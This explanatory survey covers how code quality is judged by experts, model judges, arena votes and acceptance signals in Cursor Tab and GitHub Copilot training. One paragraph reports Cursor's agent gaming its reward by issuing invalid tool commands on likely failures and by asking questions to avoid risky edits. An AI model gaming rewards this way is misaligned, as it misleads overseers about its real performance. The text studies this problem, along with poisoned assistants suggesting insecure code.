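The experts also explained their ratings for 514 pairs on which they had only a slight preference. The researchers compared some of these reasons with GPT-5 mini's and found that the model sometimes considered other qualities when asked to judge efficiency. In one pair, both programs choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag. An expert slightly preferred the faster program because the other tries every combination and becomes impractical as the number of items grows. GPT-5 mini strongly preferred the slow program, partly because it also returned the chosen items. Mokhova and colleagues treat such cases as a weakness in the model's judgement, but the task description asked for the chosen items, so this reason had some merit.

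The models showed a clearer weakness when researchers asked 13 of them to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and separately between two programs that fitted those descriptions. Random choices would match half the time. GPT-5 mini's choices matched 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 27% and Gemini 3 Flash's 35%, so these models tended to choose one style in the descriptions and the opposite style in the code. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time, but only because it chose by position, and it kept choosing the same position when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

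### Training a model to judge pairs

Judging is easier to measure when one program is objectively better. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, trained models called CodeFavor to pick the better of two programs. The prompt contains an instruction, the two programs and a criterion such as security. One version of CodeFavor answers with a single token, "A" or "B", and the other explains its choice in words. The single-token version learns to predict the right letter, much as in SFT, but each training example contains both a better and a worse program.

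The researchers made the training pairs in two ways:

- They took 22,469 commits from real Python projects. Llama 3 70B explained each change, discarded trivial ones, and rewrote the code before and after the change as a clear pair. This gave 20,641 pairs.
- They had the smaller Llama 3 8B write programs for 50,661 instructions, then had Llama 3 70B criticise and revise them. It judged 82% of the programs worth revising, which gave 41,595 pairs of a draft and its revision.

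A Mistral 7B judge trained on the critiques chose the correct program 64.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for one trained on the commits. The judge trained on the commits did better on efficiency, scoring 69.3% against 64.8%.

For the test, Liu and colleagues built 660 pairs that differ in correctness, 352 in speed and 207 in security, and had three developers judge each pair. They added 145 pairs for which developers had agreed on the program they would use. The table shows how often each judge chose the better program, counting a tie as half a correct choice. The CodeFavor models combine both kinds of training data.

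| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Developers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.7% | 76.0% | 96.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.5% | 71.9% | 90.3% | 58.6% |
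| Llama 3 8B with CodeFavor (explains) | 58.2% | 75.0% | 98.6% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 66.6% | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Mistral 7B with CodeFavor (single token) | 62.4% | 64.8% | 95.7% | 60.7% |

Before this training, the small models judged correctness no better than chance. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B could solve 61% of HumanEval in Sivapiran and Uddin's experiment, and many of the correctness pairs come from HumanEval problems. A model can therefore solve most problems of this kind and still fail to tell a correct program from a faulty one. After training on comparisons, both small models outperformed Llama 3 70B, the model that had criticised the drafts. A larger model's revision is probably better than the draft in most cases, even when that model couldn't have told which of the two was better.

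The developers scored far higher than every model on correctness but far lower on security. They rated 73.9% of the security pairs as equally secure, and each tie earned half a point. When they chose one option as more secure, they were right about 87% of the time, so their main difficulty was noticing the vulnerability. They weren't aware of this difficulty, as none reported low confidence in their security judgements.

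The models' near-perfect security scores may overstate how well they judge security. GPT-4o produced every secure program by repairing a vulnerable one, so a judge could do well by choosing the program with more safety checks. The correctness pairs have a similar weakness, because people wrote all the correct programs and models wrote all the faulty ones.

Comments in the code also made the judges less accurate. When the researchers left comments in the test programs, the accuracy of a CodeFavor model based on Mistral Nemo fell from 63.0% to 59.1% on correctness. When they left comments in the training programs too, it fell to 52.1%. Leaving out the criterion reduced accuracy most on security, where the same model's score fell from 95.2% to 82.6%.

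Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes labelling a task, so using three developers per task took 23.4 minutes of combined work and cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. At that rate, labelling CodeFavor's 62,236 training pairs by hand would take about 24,000 hours and cost $380,000. The single-token judge based on Mistral Nemo was about 120,000 times cheaper per task than the three developers.

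These results are from 2024, and Kadam has since found that Claude Opus 5.5 agrees with a person's readability ratings about as well as a second person does. *Themis* (2026) extends this kind of test to eight programming languages and adds memory use and readability. Liu and colleagues tested only how well models judge code, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model that learns to judge code also writes better code.

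### Votes on code

Researchers can collect human judgements more cheaply by giving people a useful tool and recording what they choose. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with a free extension for the code editor VS Code. As a developer types, the extension shows completions from two unnamed models, one above the other in random order. The developer accepts one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignores both and keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

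The researchers used the votes to rank the models by giving each model a strength. They assumed, as DPO does for pairs of programs, that a model's chance of beating another depends on the difference between their strengths. A model with a lead of 0.4, for example, would win about 60% of the votes.

The ranking's correlations with three test-based benchmarks were close to zero, at 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Its correlation with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers in a chat window, was 0.62. But the ranking covers only ten models, so these correlations are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

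The votes and the tests covered different work, so the gap also doesn't show that developers care little about correctness. Only 18% of the tasks in Copilot Arena were algorithm problems of the kind common in benchmarks. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on those problems with votes on website and server code, 28 of the 90 win rates between models changed substantially. Only six did when they compared Python with other languages.

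The median user voted within seven seconds of seeing the completions, compared with nearly eight minutes per judgement in the CodeFavor study. In seven seconds, a user can see whether a completion looks like what they were about to type, but hardly has time to test it.

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to make votes better informed by running the code. Users ask for a program, such as a web page or a game, and two unnamed models each write one. Users can try both programs and edit the code before voting. After removing short conversations and those in which no code ran, the researchers had 4,731 votes on ten models.

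They also tested how accurately 15 models could predict these votes by choosing the first program, the second or a tie. Adding the results of running the code, including screenshots, improved the predictions of 13 models. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 66.2%. People were therefore voting partly on things visible only when the program ran, which a model that judges the text alone would miss.

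BigCodeArena has thousands of votes, but its ten models make 45 pairs, which leaves about 105 votes for each pair, and fewer once ties are excluded. On those votes alone, one model has to win about 60% of the time before its lead is clearly more than chance. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which reanalyses the BigCodeArena votes, notes that people also respond to readability, efficiency and the look of a program, which running the code doesn't fully capture.

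### Whether following instructions explains the votes

Tests do not measure whether a program follows the user's other wishes. For *SWE-IF*, first released as *Vibe Checker*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 instructions that can be checked automatically, most of them based on the rules of a Python linter. Examples include keeping lines under 79 characters, limiting the number of branches in a function and documenting code in a particular format. They added five suitable instructions to each of 2,195 existing benchmark problems and tested 31 models.

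The best model followed all five instructions on only 46.75% of the practical tasks when it received them in one prompt. The extra instructions also lowered average pass rates on these tasks, by 5.76% of their original value when they came together and by 9.31% when they came one at a time as requests to revise the code.

To compare these results with human preferences, Zhong and colleagues used a ranking based on more than 800,000 votes on coding questions in LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. They gave each model a combined score,

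$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\text{IF} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Func}$$

where IF is how often the model follows a single added instruction and Func is its pass rate on the original problems. A model that follows 80% of instructions and solves 50% of problems scores 62% if $\alpha$ is 0.4. On practical tasks, the score matched the votes best with $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.7, depending on the type of correlation. Instruction-following alone predicted the ranking of models better than pass rates did on practical tasks, and worse on contest problems.

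The finding that a mixture works best is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers tried every weight from 0 to 1 and reported the best, which can't do worse than either measure alone. The correlation also doesn't show that the voters cared about line length, since they hadn't given the models these instructions. Models that follow such rules may simply be better at doing what people ask.

Instructions offer a way to handle the disagreement among Mokhova and colleagues' experts. If half of developers want more comments and half want fewer, no single set of preference pairs can suit them all, but a model that follows instructions can give each developer what they ask for.

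### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

The largest source of human judgements is developers' ordinary use of coding tools. Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts a developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The developer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, and every suggestion they don't accept is a possible negative example. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes training the model on both accepted and unaccepted suggestions.

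A simplified version of their reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Without the penalty for rejections, withholding a suggestion would never increase the average reward.

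The training needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before training can continue. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

GitHub's Copilot assistant has a similar feature. GitHub wrote in 2025 that SFT can show a model what a good suggestion is but "cannot explicitly teach the model what makes an edit suggestion bad". The company first trained the model on code changes that developers had submitted for review, which contained almost no cases where the right action was to leave the code alone. SFT on recordings of people editing code worked much better. GitHub then added reinforcement learning, in which a large reasoning model scored suggestions against criteria that engineers kept updating.

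The table compares each release with the one before it. The last column estimates how many suggestions users accepted in total by multiplying the other two changes, assuming that the published figures are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
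| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw far fewer unwanted ones. This would happen if the models had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, rather than how to write better code. That is still useful, since unwanted suggestions interrupt people. But models can learn this from good examples too, and GitHub also reduced unwanted suggestions by adding training examples in which the correct answer was to make no edit. Neither company reports how much of the improvement came from learning from bad suggestions.

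Cursor later used the same approach for its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the agent's edits became 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. They also describe two ways the model gamed the reward. At first, they discarded any attempt that included an invalid command to a tool, such as one for reading files. The model learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor's researchers fixed this by keeping the invalid commands as negative examples. The model also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

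### What a rejection means

A rejection is harder to interpret than a failed test. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) points out that a developer may reject a suggestion because it is bad or because they don't want any suggestion at that moment. A rejected suggestion may also help the developer, for instance by reminding them of a function's name. In RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's method, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a good suggestion becomes a negative example if the user takes longer than that to consider it.

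Circumstances also affect whether developers accept a suggestion. Chi and colleagues found that users were less likely to accept either completion the longer they had to wait for it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come longer after the previous one. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), researchers at JetBrains, which makes code editors, examined cases that their model had predicted wrongly and found that the choice often depended on personal preference.

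Acceptance also favours short suggestions. If each line has a 90% chance of being right, a one-line suggestion is right 90% of the time and a seven-line one only 48%, though the longer one would save more work. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) warns that a reward model trained on acceptances can learn this bias. Cursor's full reward accounts for the size of a suggestion.

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) proposes a stricter measure of acceptance that accounts for how users edit a suggestion after accepting it. A suggestion that a user accepts and then largely rewrites would count for little. The rewritten version could also serve as the preferred program in a pair, with the original as the dispreferred one.

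### Flaws that users don't notice

Later edits reveal only the faults that somebody finds. In the user study *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The size of the effect on security is uncertain. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment, on C code, in which an assistant led to only 10% more security bugs.

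Professional developers miss such flaws too. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) describes a laboratory study in which 30 of them used tools that an attacker could have corrupted to suggest insecure code. Developers using the tool that generated whole pieces of code wrote vulnerable programs in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers and found that their assistants wrote plausible but incompletely secured code unless the engineers explicitly asked for security.

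Developers can also miss slow code. In the CodeFavor study, developers who had several minutes to compare two programs still chose the slower one in about a fifth of the cases where they made a choice.

Suppose Tab suggests the injectable database lookup, and the developer tries it with "Alice", gets the right record and keeps it. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the suggestion gets 0.75, the same as the safe version would, and training makes the injectable lookup more probable. Checking whether the edit stays in the code doesn't help, because an unnoticed vulnerability stays there too.
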